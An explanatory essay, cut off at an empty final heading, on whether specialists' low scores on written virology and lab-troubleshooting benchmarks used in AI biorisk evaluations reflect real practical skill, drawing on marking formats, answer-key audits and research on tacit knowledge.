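# Do specialists' scores on written laboratory tests track practical skill?

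## What is the dispute over specialists' test scores?

Each question on a written troubleshooting test describes a problem in laboratory work, such as a failed experiment or an image that is hard to interpret. Test takers write an answer or choose from a list of options, and do no physical work. AI companies and outside evaluators give biology tests of this kind to AI models to judge how much a model could help someone who wanted to misuse the science.

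A model's score means little by itself, so evaluators compare it with an *expert baseline*, the score that human specialists get on the same test. On some tests, practising specialists answer fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, while leading models in 2026 answer more than half.

Models have overtaken specialists on these written tests. Whether that is worrying depends on whether the scores track *practical skill*, the ability to get a working result from real materials, equipment or systems. If they don't, the models may only be better at a kind of exam that has little to do with laboratory work.

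### The Virology Capabilities Test

The clearest case is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in April 2025 by SecureBio, which works on pandemic prevention, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. A forum summary, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists.

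In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a staff virologist explains that the group built the test to measure tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words or has never been written down. Researchers share it in lab meetings and corridors. When an experiment fails, they have to interpret an ambiguous result, often by eye, and decide what to do next, and much of what they need for this is tacit. Many existing benchmarks missed these skills because they were exam-style quizzes on published facts.

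The test has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. They cover virology methods that could serve both beneficial and harmful ends, along with closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material that it thought too hazardous to include. By its count, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. (Accounts of the test differ in small ways. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published in the week of the test's release, gives 57 virologists and places o3 at the 95th percentile.)

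To get the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions tailored to the methods they had named as areas of expertise. According to AI Frontiers, nobody answered a question they had helped write or review. The experts SecureBio recruited had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, with an average of almost six years.

The two headline percentages are not fully comparable, because o3 answered the whole test and each virologist answered only part of it. The 94% figure is fairer, because SecureBio compared the model with each virologist on only the questions that virologist answered. Still, an individual's score on a short set of questions is noisy. On another SecureBio test, which covers very rare biological knowledge, one specialist outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but had answered only two questions.

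Even so, the gap remains and has grown. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) reports that the top model score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025, by which time o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any specialist who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026. Anthropic reported 58% for its Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

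The highest of these 2026 figures, 67.4%, comes from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published in August. SpaceXAI reports it without the answer format or a human baseline, so it may not be comparable with the others. Differences of a few points between models mean little. When Anthropic updated its own version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5 from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. A lead of thirty points or more over the specialists is too large to discount in this way.

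### Three readings of the low scores

Perhaps specialists know less than everyone assumed. SecureBio holds a mild version of this view. Each answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, so a low score means that one virologist working alone often misses the answer several would agree on. On this account, models do well because their training data contain the pooled judgement of the whole field. The SecureBio virologist found the result surprising but also familiar, because the usual response to a failed experiment during a PhD was to take it to several colleagues, each of whom had spent years on variations of one technique.

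If that is right, the 22% score may fairly reflect how virologists perform alone with a web browser, and they can still do their work because they rarely work alone.

 The score would then be accurate and still tell very little about what that virologist's laboratory can achieve.

Another possibility is that the test measures something narrower than competence. SecureBio sought problems that virologists think a person is most likely to fail at without experienced guidance, and it removed questions a non-expert could answer by looking them up. A surgeon tested only on complications that had made colleagues call for help would probably look mediocre too. Most of a specialist's work is more routine, and the score can't be used to estimate how many ordinary problems they can solve.

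Bryce Cai, a SecureBio researcher, concedes in a talk that VCT is "pretty limited" because it covers only single-turn conversations (Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*). A researcher at the bench can try something, look at the result and try again. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, also point out that multiple-choice tests generally miss the physical part of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing. They add that sceptics may make too much of this, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it well above the other obstacles.

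AI Frontiers takes the opposite view, calling the test "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability" because the questions are practical, specific and often drawn from problems the contributors had met in their experiments. The virologists lend this some support. When SecureBio asked some of them whether a model that matched their performance on such problems would speed up their research, almost all expected large gains, though all said they did not use language models in their work at the time. So the questions are probably relevant to the job, but this doesn't show that people who answer more of them correctly are better at it.

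Scores also depend on how a test is marked. In the multiple-response format that SecureBio uses for some of its tests, the taker must select every correct option, which is much harder than picking one. The answer keys may also contain mistakes, as SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with them. Specialists' averages vary widely between tests. AI Frontiers cites 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-bench, two tests of reasoning about laboratory protocols, and 60% on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The questions differ between tests, and presumably the specialists do too, so marking cannot explain all the variation. But when experts' averages range from 22% to 79%, much of the score must depend on the test.

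However, strict marking does not easily explain the models' lead. SecureBio compared o3 and the virologists on the same questions, so strict marking should have lowered both scores. Hard tests also do not always favour models. Specialists did badly on BioLP-bench too, but the best model score that AI Frontiers could cite in April 2025 was 34%, slightly below the specialists' score.

All three explanations could be partly true, but they predict different results. If specialists lack knowledge they need, those with higher scores should get more experiments to work. If the questions cover only a small part of the job, a virologist could score badly and still be good at lab work. If the marking is too harsh, more lenient marking would raise everyone's score without changing the ranking much.

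### A person's skill and a model's hazard

Arguments about VCT often conflate two inferences that need different evidence. The first infers a person's skill from their score, for example that a virologist who got 22% is poor at troubleshooting. The second infers the harm a model could enable from the model's score, for example that because a model outscores virologists, anyone with an account now has a virologist's abilities.

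The inference about people requires *criterion validity*, which is how well a test score predicts the outcome it is meant to stand for. The theory part of a driving test has high criterion validity if the people who do well on it go on to drive well. To measure criterion validity, researchers have to record both the score and the outcome for the same people and calculate the correlation, which is 0 if the score doesn't help predict the outcome and 1 if the two rise together perfectly. SecureBio took care that its questions were important, hard to look up and correctly answered. That makes the test better, but expert review of the questions can't establish criterion validity.

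The inference about models requires measuring *uplift*, which is how much better people do with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. The natural way to measure it is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare the results. A model with an excellent score could still provide little uplift, because its user may not know what to ask, may be unable to carry out the advice, or may have no suitable laboratory. SecureBio acknowledges that users may not know what to ask, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the same patient AI models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, where VCT-style advice becomes useful. This prediction is plausible, but VCT did not test any beginners at the bench.

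Ho and Berg seem right that low scores on these tests are more informative than high ones. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but a high score leaves the risk "highly ambiguous" because so much of the real task lies outside the test. They do think that beating specialists on VCT makes the worry especially credible, since the questions are so hard, and they supported Anthropic's decision in 2025 to adopt stronger safeguards as a precaution. They argue that the scores make the danger hard to rule out, not that the scores demonstrate it.

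The AI Frontiers commentary argues that a few hundred people from top virology programmes once had these skills, that language models now offer them to hundreds of millions, and that the risk of a deliberate release therefore grows by orders of magnitude. This conclusion holds only if access to a model amounts to having the skills. Yet the same commentary observes that real virologists, whose skills are enough to cause serious harm, score below the leading models. If people with low scores can have dangerous skills, then the score is not the same as the skill, and a model's high score doesn't prove that it can give users the skill.

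SecureBio is more careful, stating that VCT does not measure hazardousness as such. In *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe the team's 2025 work as an effort to move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

The two inferences are in tension, which tends to go unnoticed. The lower the specialists' scores, the more impressive it looks when a model beats them, but the harder it is to believe that an individual must know the answers to do virology, since these specialists do virology. The best reply is SecureBio's point about colleagues. A laboratory's members may hold the knowledge collectively even if none of them has much of it individually. An amateur working alone has no colleagues to ask, so a model could fill that gap. This may well be correct, but testing it would require having amateurs attempt laboratory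 work, and more written questions would not help.

Developers have drawn different conclusions from their results. Anthropic treats any VCT score at or above the specialists' 22.1% as notable. It judged that Mythos 5.1's results, together with its other tests, support the assessment that the model may have crossed one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological risk. SpaceXAI reported a higher VCT score for Grok 4.6 and concluded that the model's results on dual-use knowledge indicated limited uplift for someone already trained.

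### The missing comparison

The obvious way to find out whether specialists' scores track their practical skill would be to give virologists the test and then watch them work at the bench. No published study appears to have done this for VCT or any similar test.

Some work comes close to testing whether specialists' scores track practical skill. In 2025 SecureBio said that it and others would soon study whether AI assistance improves results in real laboratories. Those studies could give a clear answer about uplift without clarifying what a specialist's score of 22% means. Cai mentions that SecureBio has checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory, but this is evidence about the models' output rather than the people in the baseline. Researchers are still studying the wider question of how scores relate to real danger. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*,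 announced a review of hundreds of papers devoted mostly to that question.

Cost is probably part of the explanation. Ho and Berg give it as the reason developers' evaluations had not included laboratory trials by mid-2025, and specialists' time is expensive even before laboratory costs. The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from how the tests are put together and marked, from other occupations in which the same people have taken written and practical examinations, and from trials that gave AI models to novices, people with little or no hands-on laboratory experience.

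## Why do specialists score low on these tests?

Several of the likely causes are in the test itself. Strict marking, a preference for difficult questions and mistakes in the answer key can lower anyone's score, including an AI model's. Other causes apply mainly to people. Specialists know their own field much better than neighbouring ones, they may have little time or little reason to try hard, and they answer alone although they normally work in groups.

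### All-or-nothing marking

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that VCT uses the strict multiple-response format, so a test-taker who misjudges one choice gets no credit for the question.

Suppose each question has five statements, all of which must be judged correctly. If a specialist judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, and a mistake on one doesn't affect the others, the specialist would on average get 0.74^5, or about 22%, of the questions right. Someone who judges 85% of statements correctly would get 0.85^5, or about 44%. These are roughly the scores of the virologists and of OpenAI's o3, so a twofold gap in scores could come from an 11-point gap in accuracy on individual statements.

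The figure of five statements per question is an illustrative assumption. If each question had four statements, the same two scores would imply accuracies of about 69% and 81% per statement. With ten statements, they would imply about 86% and 92%. In each case the specialist judges most statements correctly but still gets most questions wrong.

The assumption that mistakes are independent matters more. At the opposite extreme, a test taker either knows the full answer to a question or tosses a coin for each of its five statements. A score of 22% then means knowing the answer to about 20% of the questions, and 44% means about 42%, so the model really would be able to answer about twice as many questions without guessing. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Averages over whole questions can't show where, but accuracy on individual statements would help.

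There is some direct evidence on how the format affects scores. OpenAI first tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an early variant of VCT that required a single answer, and both scored 59%. Reed and colleagues point out that when SecureBio later required all the correct choices, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The two question sets differed slightly, so marking may not account for all of either drop. Still, the stricter format separated two models that had scored the same, so a change of marking can change how test takers compare as well as how high they score.

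People also seem to do better on an easier format. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test built from 350 of SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions and gives an average human score of 40%, nearly double the 22% on the published VCT. The difference is in the expected direction, but the questions and the people may also differ between the two tests, so it can't all be attributed to marking.

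Mixing the formats produces misleading comparisons. Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model gave no human scores for its chemistry and biology tests. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, and the model appeared to beat the experts on three tests and to be plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, they note that the human score for VCT came from the harder format and the model's score from the easier one. This difference favours the model.

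### Questions chosen because they are hard

Test writers have good reasons to look for obscure questions. A question that anyone can answer with a search engine is a poor measure of experience, and a model may have seen the answer in training. OpenAI wrote its test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that has worked with dangerous biological agents in a national security setting. They intended the troubleshooting questions to be answerable only by people who had tried the protocol (the written procedure for an experiment). To answer some of the tacit knowledge questions, a person outside the field would have to track down the people who wrote the relevant papers.

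For another test, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out procedures they had used, altering at least several steps of any that came from a publication. The scientists then described realistic mistakes and the failures that resulted. After independent review, the test had 52 protocols with three questions each. Twelve other PhD scientists took it, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Such a low score is less surprising given that each question concerned another scientist's unpublished version of a procedure.

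Obscurity lowers models' scores too. In August 2025, o3 was the best model on TroubleshootingBench but scored below 36.4%. The typical scientist also scored below 36.4%, and may have scored lower than o3.

A selection process disadvantages different groups depending on who failed the questions during it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) assembled a very difficult test across many academic subjects by keeping questions that leading models had failed and removing those that were easy to search for. This guarantees low initial scores for models but has no such direct effect on specialists' scores. SecureBio's filter for VCT, based on non-experts' web searches, makes the test harder for people who rely on searching, and it may leave in some questions that a model can answer from its training.

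Specialists can score below half even on questions about common problems, which makes it harder to believe that they do badly only because test writers look for rare ones. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry on troubleshooting questions about problems that people commonly meet in experimental work. UK AISI also wrote image-based questions about problems a novice would face, such as contamination or an instrument reading, and experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of these. UK AISI did design its wider question sets to be difficult, but the subject matter of these questions is fairly ordinary.

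The table compares human scores on these tests. About four in five people score at or below the 80th percentile, and a consensus score is the score for several experts' combined answer.

| Test | Form of answer | Who took it | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Select every correct choice | Virologists, in their own sub-areas | 22.1% (average) |
| SecureBio virology questions, as used by OpenAI | Multiple choice | Human baseline group | 40% (average) |
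| TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI | Short written answer | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% (80th percentile) |
| ProtocolQA, adapted by OpenAI | Short written answer | 19 PhD scientists | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, OpenAI | Multiple choice | PhD experts | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) |
| Biology troubleshooting, UK AISI | Open-ended answer | PhD holders or equivalent | 44% |
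| Chemistry troubleshooting, UK AISI | Open-ended answer | PhD holders or equivalent | 38% |

UK AISI reports the models' lead in relative terms, which is easy to misread. The experts score 44%, and the best models score almost 90% higher than that, which is a little over 80% of the available marks.

ProtocolQA is the most instructive case because specialists have taken it in two forms. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research, made the original by planting errors in public protocols and asking multiple-choice questions about them. The 79% that AI Frontiers cites for human experts presumably refers to this version. OpenAI made 108 of the questions open-ended, so that they would be harder and more realistic, and recruited 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience to answer them. Their median score was 42%, and even their consensus answers scored only 54%.

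The two groups were different, so the gap between 79% and 42% is only a rough guide to how much the answer options help. But the planted errors were supposed to be egregious and the protocols were common, so obscurity can't be the main reason the typical scientist missed more than half. Part of the reason may be that finding an error unprompted is harder than recognising it in a list, and in this respect the lower score is probably closer to real laboratory work.

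The test is further from practical work in another respect. Ho and Berg doubt that artificial errors resemble real ones, and they point out that someone doing the work could consult the correct public protocol. A scientist who misses a planted error in the test might well find it by comparing the altered protocol with the original.

### Answer keys that specialists dispute

A test taker can also lose marks for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. The best evidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, which is not a laboratory test but includes many biology and chemistry questions. FutureHouse used human reviewers and an AI-backed analysis to check the answers to these questions against published research. It found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

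If all of those answers were wrong, a chemist or biologist who knew the truth every time would score only about 71%.

The organisers' own estimate was lower. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count as disagreement. The error rate therefore depends partly on how many reviewers must disagree before an answer counts as wrong, and some of these questions may have no answer that the whole field would accept. The organisers also did not expect the original reviewers to spend more than five minutes verifying a question.

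A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that faulty questions lower models' scores. Experts examined all 2,500 questions, and AI models attempted them as a cross-check. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the rest had defects other than a wrong answer, such as missing information or an ambiguous statement. Eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

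These gains may be slightly inflated, because Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to suggest corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but the suggestions could have shifted some answers towards those that models tend to give. The main finding, that bad answer keys had lowered the models' scores, is still hard to dismiss. Bad keys would presumably lower a specialist's score too.

No comparable public audit of VCT appears to exist, but errors in its answer key would have to be widespread to fully explain the virologists' low scores. If a fifth of the key's answers were wrong, anyone who knew the right answers would be marked wrong on those questions. In that case, correcting the key would raise the virologists' average from 22% to about 28%, assuming they did as well on the corrected questions as on the rest. On the same assumption, o3's score would rise from 44% to 55%, and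 the ratio between the two would not change. More than half of the key would have to be wrong for corrections to raise the virologists' average to 50%.

A flawed answer key could favour models. A specialist whose own laboratory does things differently may have good reasons to reject the consensus behind a VCT answer, while a model trained on the whole field's writings may be more inclined to give the conventional answer. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by asking specialists to defend the answers they lost marks for.

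### Narrow expertise and limited effort

The "experts" in these comparisons have quite different backgrounds. For its biology and chemistry questions, UK AISI recruited people with PhDs in relevant subjects or equivalent professional experience, such as more than four years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that policy background may be excellent at judging biological risk but have no idea why a particular experiment failed. Scientists from virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering wrote TroubleshootingBench, and someone who has spent a career in one of these fields may never have used the techniques of another.

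Models don't specialize in one field the way a specialist does, since their training covers all of these subjects. The broader the test, the more this should help them against any individual specialist.

But narrow expertise explains less of the virologists' low scores on VCT than one might expect. Even on questions matched to their own methods, they have the lowest average in the table. If narrow expertise is the reason, the questions must differ from what they know in finer details, such as one laboratory's variant of a method. That is quite possible, because much of a specialist's knowledge concerns the particular cells, equipment and materials they have used for years. But the specialists chose the subjects themselves, which makes it harder to call the test an unfair measure of their expertise.

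Of the causes of low scores, limited time and low motivation have the least evidence. A scientist who answers a long list of awkward questions for a fee or as a favour may well stop thinking sooner than one whose own project depends on the answer. No published study appears to have measured how much this lowers scores on troubleshooting tests. A study could do so without much difficulty by giving comparable specialists different time limits or offering some of them a bonus for correct answers.

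Models also do worse when they reason less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, scored 5.2% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools at its lowest reasoning level and 14.9% at its highest. But evaluators looking for dangerous abilities try to get the model's best performance. For its biological tests of this model, OpenAI used the highest level, gave the model further training on relevant expert data and let it browse the web. If the specialists it was compared with were tired or hurried, only the model was tested at its best.

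Evaluators can at least disclose such differences. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, then proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under this standard, a developer that compares a model with people should report who they were, how it recruited them, how it elicited their performance, what they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. One reason for these rules is that developers may call a model "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise, a problem for which McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2025).

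These rules govern disclosure and set no minimum quality, so a developer could follow them and still report a baseline from a few poorly motivated volunteers. But readers would then know how weak the baseline was, which they often can't tell now.

### One specialist against a group

OpenAI's results give some idea of how many points specialists lose by answering alone. On its test of tacit knowledge, the experts' consensus answer scored 80%, while an individual at the 80th percentile scored 63%. On the open-ended ProtocolQA, the consensus scored 12 points higher than the median scientist. The 17-point gap on the first test is more impressive, because an individual at the 80th percentile already outscores most of the experts.

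The earlier five-statement example shows why pooling could matter so much under strict marking. Suppose three virologists, each right on about 74% of statements, vote on every statement and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 83% of the time, so the group will get 40% of the questions completely right, against 22% for each member alone. With five virologists, the majority is right about 89% of the time and the group's score rises to 54%, about what GPT-5.6 Sol scored on VCT in 2026.

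Real groups would probably gain less from a vote. Virologists read the same textbooks and learn from each other, so they will share some misconceptions, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes. The 12-point gain on ProtocolQA suggests this, although open-ended answers are also harder to combine than votes. But colleagues who discuss a problem may do better than those who only vote, because one person who has seen the same failure before can persuade the rest.

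A developer's conclusion can depend on whether it compares its models with an individual expert or a group. Reed and colleagues note that a score below that of human experts can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. In August 2025, every model that OpenAI tested on tacit knowledge scored above the strong individual's 63%, but none scored above the consensus score of 80%. Whether the models crossed the threshold therefore depends on which experts OpenAI had in mind.

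## What does practical skill contain that a written answer leaves out?

Better marking and more accurate answer keys would make specialists' scores fairer, but even a perfect written test would not include hands-on laboratory work. Philosophers and sociologists have long studied what that work requires. Their research helps explain how someone could be good at the job and bad at the test, or the reverse. It also bears on a dispute about why past attempts to make biological weapons failed.

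### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something can't be reduced to knowing facts about it. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

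Telling the weak player when each maxim applies would not be enough, because that would be one more maxim he would need to know how to apply. However many facts he learns, at some point he must simply be able to make the right move. Ryle thinks an experimentalist's skill likewise lies in making experiments and not in "reciting maxims of technology".

People can also have a practical skill without being able to explain it well. Ryle points out that people can argue well without ever having heard of formal logic. Similarly, a virologist might rescue failing experiments for years yet be poor at explaining on paper how to do it.

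This argument works better against factual quizzes than against troubleshooting tests such as VCT. Someone who works out why an unfamiliar experiment failed has applied knowledge to a new case, which the weak chess player can't do. Ryle treats making judgements as an activity that people can do well or badly. A good answer on a troubleshooting test therefore shows know-how in diagnosis, but not necessarily the ability to carry out the experiment.

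Philosophers still disagree about whether Ryle identified two types of knowledge. Snowdon, in an address also called *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions the division. This disagreement matters little for testing. Ryle's example shows that a person could have the facts without the skill, but only observation can show how often this happens.

### Unwritten, bodily and shared knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. Cyclists stay upright by steering in the direction they are falling, and Polanyi wrote out the rule that the radius of the turn should be proportional to the speed squared divided by the angle of lean. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

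The sociologist of science Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what prevents people from writing it down. People could describe the first kind, but they keep it secret or don't realise that others need it. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as a cyclist's balance, is held in trained hands and senses. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the conventions of a language, belongs to a society or group.

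Written questions can test practical knowledge that simply hasn't been written down, and VCT does so deliberately. An editorial in Nature gives an example of such knowledge. Western physicists wanted to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire cylinders, and a translated Russian paper mentioned a fatty film on the threads that held the cylinders. The physicists struggled for years with various lubricants before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear to grease it.

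Nature describes this habit as know-how that only direct contact can pass on, yet one sentence is enough to describe it. A test writer could easily turn it into a question now, but nobody could have done so before someone noticed it. A test of unwritten knowledge therefore covers only what specialists have become aware of.

The models score highly on VCT, even though it excludes easily searched questions. Unless they are exploiting clues in the answer options, this suggests that much of the knowledge specialists regard as tacit can be found in, or worked out from, the models' training data.

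Somatic tacit knowledge is much harder to test in writing. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera points out that an instruction to handle a sample gently doesn't specify how gently. Olvera writes that experienced researchers judge this by feel, and that students sometimes try more than fifty times before they can measure out a liquid properly. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was a slight exaggeration, and that basic coordination is enough for the vast majority of solutions. Neither gives systematic evidence, but they agree that people learn the skill by practising it.

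Written tests can cover some of what a trained eye can do by including pictures, as most VCT questions do. But someone else has already decided what was worth photographing, while a researcher at the bench has to notice it without that help. Photographs also leave out smell and touch.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that teams create communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. This is narrower than Collins's collective kind, which belongs to a whole society rather than one team. If she is right, pooling the written answers of a laboratory's members would still miss part of what the laboratory can do, and testers would have to watch the team at work.

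### The laser that nobody could build from papers

Collins's classic evidence that written instructions can fall short comes from a study of physicists. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, called the TEA laser, and other laboratories tried to copy it. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their scientists in depth (*The TEA Set*, 1974). He later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. The laser suited the study because there was little room for argument about whether a copy worked.

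Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a successful laser. It didn't work, they couldn't explain why, and they gave up.

The scientists with working lasers often couldn't have written complete instructions, because they didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of an important part and gave the impression that it had to be made very precisely. One of the laboratories trying to copy the laser couldn't make the part that precisely. Another shaped it roughly with a file, and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

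In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins identified one of the missing details, which was that a certain connection had to be short. Scientists who had seen a working laser copied its layout and kept the connection short, while those with only a circuit diagram arranged the parts in a more natural way that made it too long. Collins offers this as an example of tacit knowledge, yet he explains it in a few sentences, and it would make a good troubleshooting question. At least in this case, writing could have conveyed the missing detail, but people had left it out.

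Collins acknowledged other reasons the papers failed. The laboratories were competing, and scientists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing more. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first, and published methods are often incomplete. He also thought the field was probably unusually favourable to his argument, since it was too new for anyone to have learned its tricks as a student. Virologists who use established techniques learn many of the tricks during their training.

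The physicists who failed presumably knew enough about lasers to do well in a written exam. Collins didn't test this, but if this is true, an exam would have been a poor way to predict which laboratories would succeed, and a list of who had visited whom would have been much better.

### A sociologist who passed for a physicist

In 2006 Collins published a test of the opposite case, in which someone answers well but can't do the work. He had spent more than thirty years studying the physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. He could discuss their field with them over dinner but, as he explains in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he could not do the calculations, contribute to the papers or help build the apparatus.

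A gravitational wave physicist set seven technical questions. A second physicist in the field and Collins, who is not a physicist, each answered them in writing. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers and tried to work out which were Collins's. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the real physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news report from the time, gives the same figures.

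Collins insists that this was not a hoax. He believes he understood the physics, having learned it by talking to physicists. He calls this *interactional expertise*, as opposed to the *contributory expertise* of those who can do the research themselves.

A decade later, Collins repeated the test with eight new questions and a more careful design. Four gravitational wave physicists marked the answers, which he had put in random order. The maximum score was 32. Three specialists averaged 27, and Collins scored 25, although he thought his expertise had faded. Three physicists and astronomers from the specialists' department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17.

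The working scientists, with 19 points to Collins's 25, could presumably have done far more of the calculations and practical work than he could. The scores reflected who had taken part in the field's conversations and had little to do with who could do physics.

This evidence still comes from only one unusual person and a handful of markers. Most of the questions were about principles, and none was about why a particular piece of equipment had failed. A fixed answer key, like the one for VCT, also leaves less room for a fluent writer to impress the marker. But the specialists gave Collins high marks for understanding, and he would probably have scored well against a key based on their views too.

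Specialist knowledge without practical skill must be rare among people, because few outsiders spend decades talking to specialists. It is normal for a language model, which learns mostly from text and has no hands.

Collins thinks interactional expertise is enough for reasonable technical judgements, and he compares it with the expertise of peer reviewers and managers of technical projects. If he is right, a model could still give good advice to someone who does the physical work.

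In his laser study, however, every laboratory that passed on the technique had built a working laser itself. Two scientists described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. An adviser can evidently satisfy a specialist and still leave out something a learner needs. Written tests compare the adviser's answers with those of specialists, so they could easily miss the omission.

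### Skills that take days and skills that take years

The importance of the skills a written test leaves out depends on how hard they are to learn. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an essay by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors that SecureBio published in October 2026, objects to treating tacit knowledge as a single obstacle. It arranges laboratory skills on a scale from routine execution to expert judgement. The table gives the essay's estimates of how long each skill takes to learn. The last column, which is not part of the essay's scale, is a rough assessment of how much of each skill a written question can test.

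| Skill | Time to learn (SecureBio's estimate) | What a written question can test |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Almost nothing |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Whether the person can spot a missing or wrong step |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Most of it, given a good description or image |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | The reasoning, but not the trial and error |
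| Diagnosing failures that no documentation covers | Years | The diagnosis, once someone has described the failure |

VCT mostly tests the skills near the bottom of the table, and UK AISI's questions about common problems test those in the middle. If SecureBio's estimates are right, written troubleshooting tests therefore concentrate on the skills that take longest to learn, and much of what they leave out can be learned in days or weeks.

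SecureBio expects people to learn to recognise common problems within months, yet UK AISI's experts scored only 44% on biology questions about them. Experts with years of experience should do much better. The questions may have covered techniques they had never used, or recognising common failures may take longer to learn than SecureBio thinks. People who easily recognise a failure in their own laboratory may also struggle to recognise it in someone else's description.

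The estimates come from the SecureBio scientists' own experience, about sixty years of laboratory work in total, not from measurements of how fast beginners learn. Jia and colleagues add that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter the biological engineering competition iGEM, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

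These figures show that basic laboratory skills are common, but not that people can easily learn them alone. Most of these students had teachers and a working laboratory, and a biology degree doesn't guarantee practical skill. The teenagers are better evidence that people can learn without an institution. But people who fail at home rarely write about it, so we don't know how many of those who try succeed.

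A procedure can also be difficult even if each step is easy. If a beginner gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the whole procedure will work only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). With up to three attempts at each step, the success rate rises to about 99%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how persistence can make up for clumsiness. Jia and colleagues also argue that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. But repeating a failed step helps only someone who notices it failed. A beginner who discovers the mistake at the end has to start again without knowing where it happened. This is a reason to take troubleshooting ability seriously even if manual skill is easy to acquire.

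### The argument from past weapons programmes

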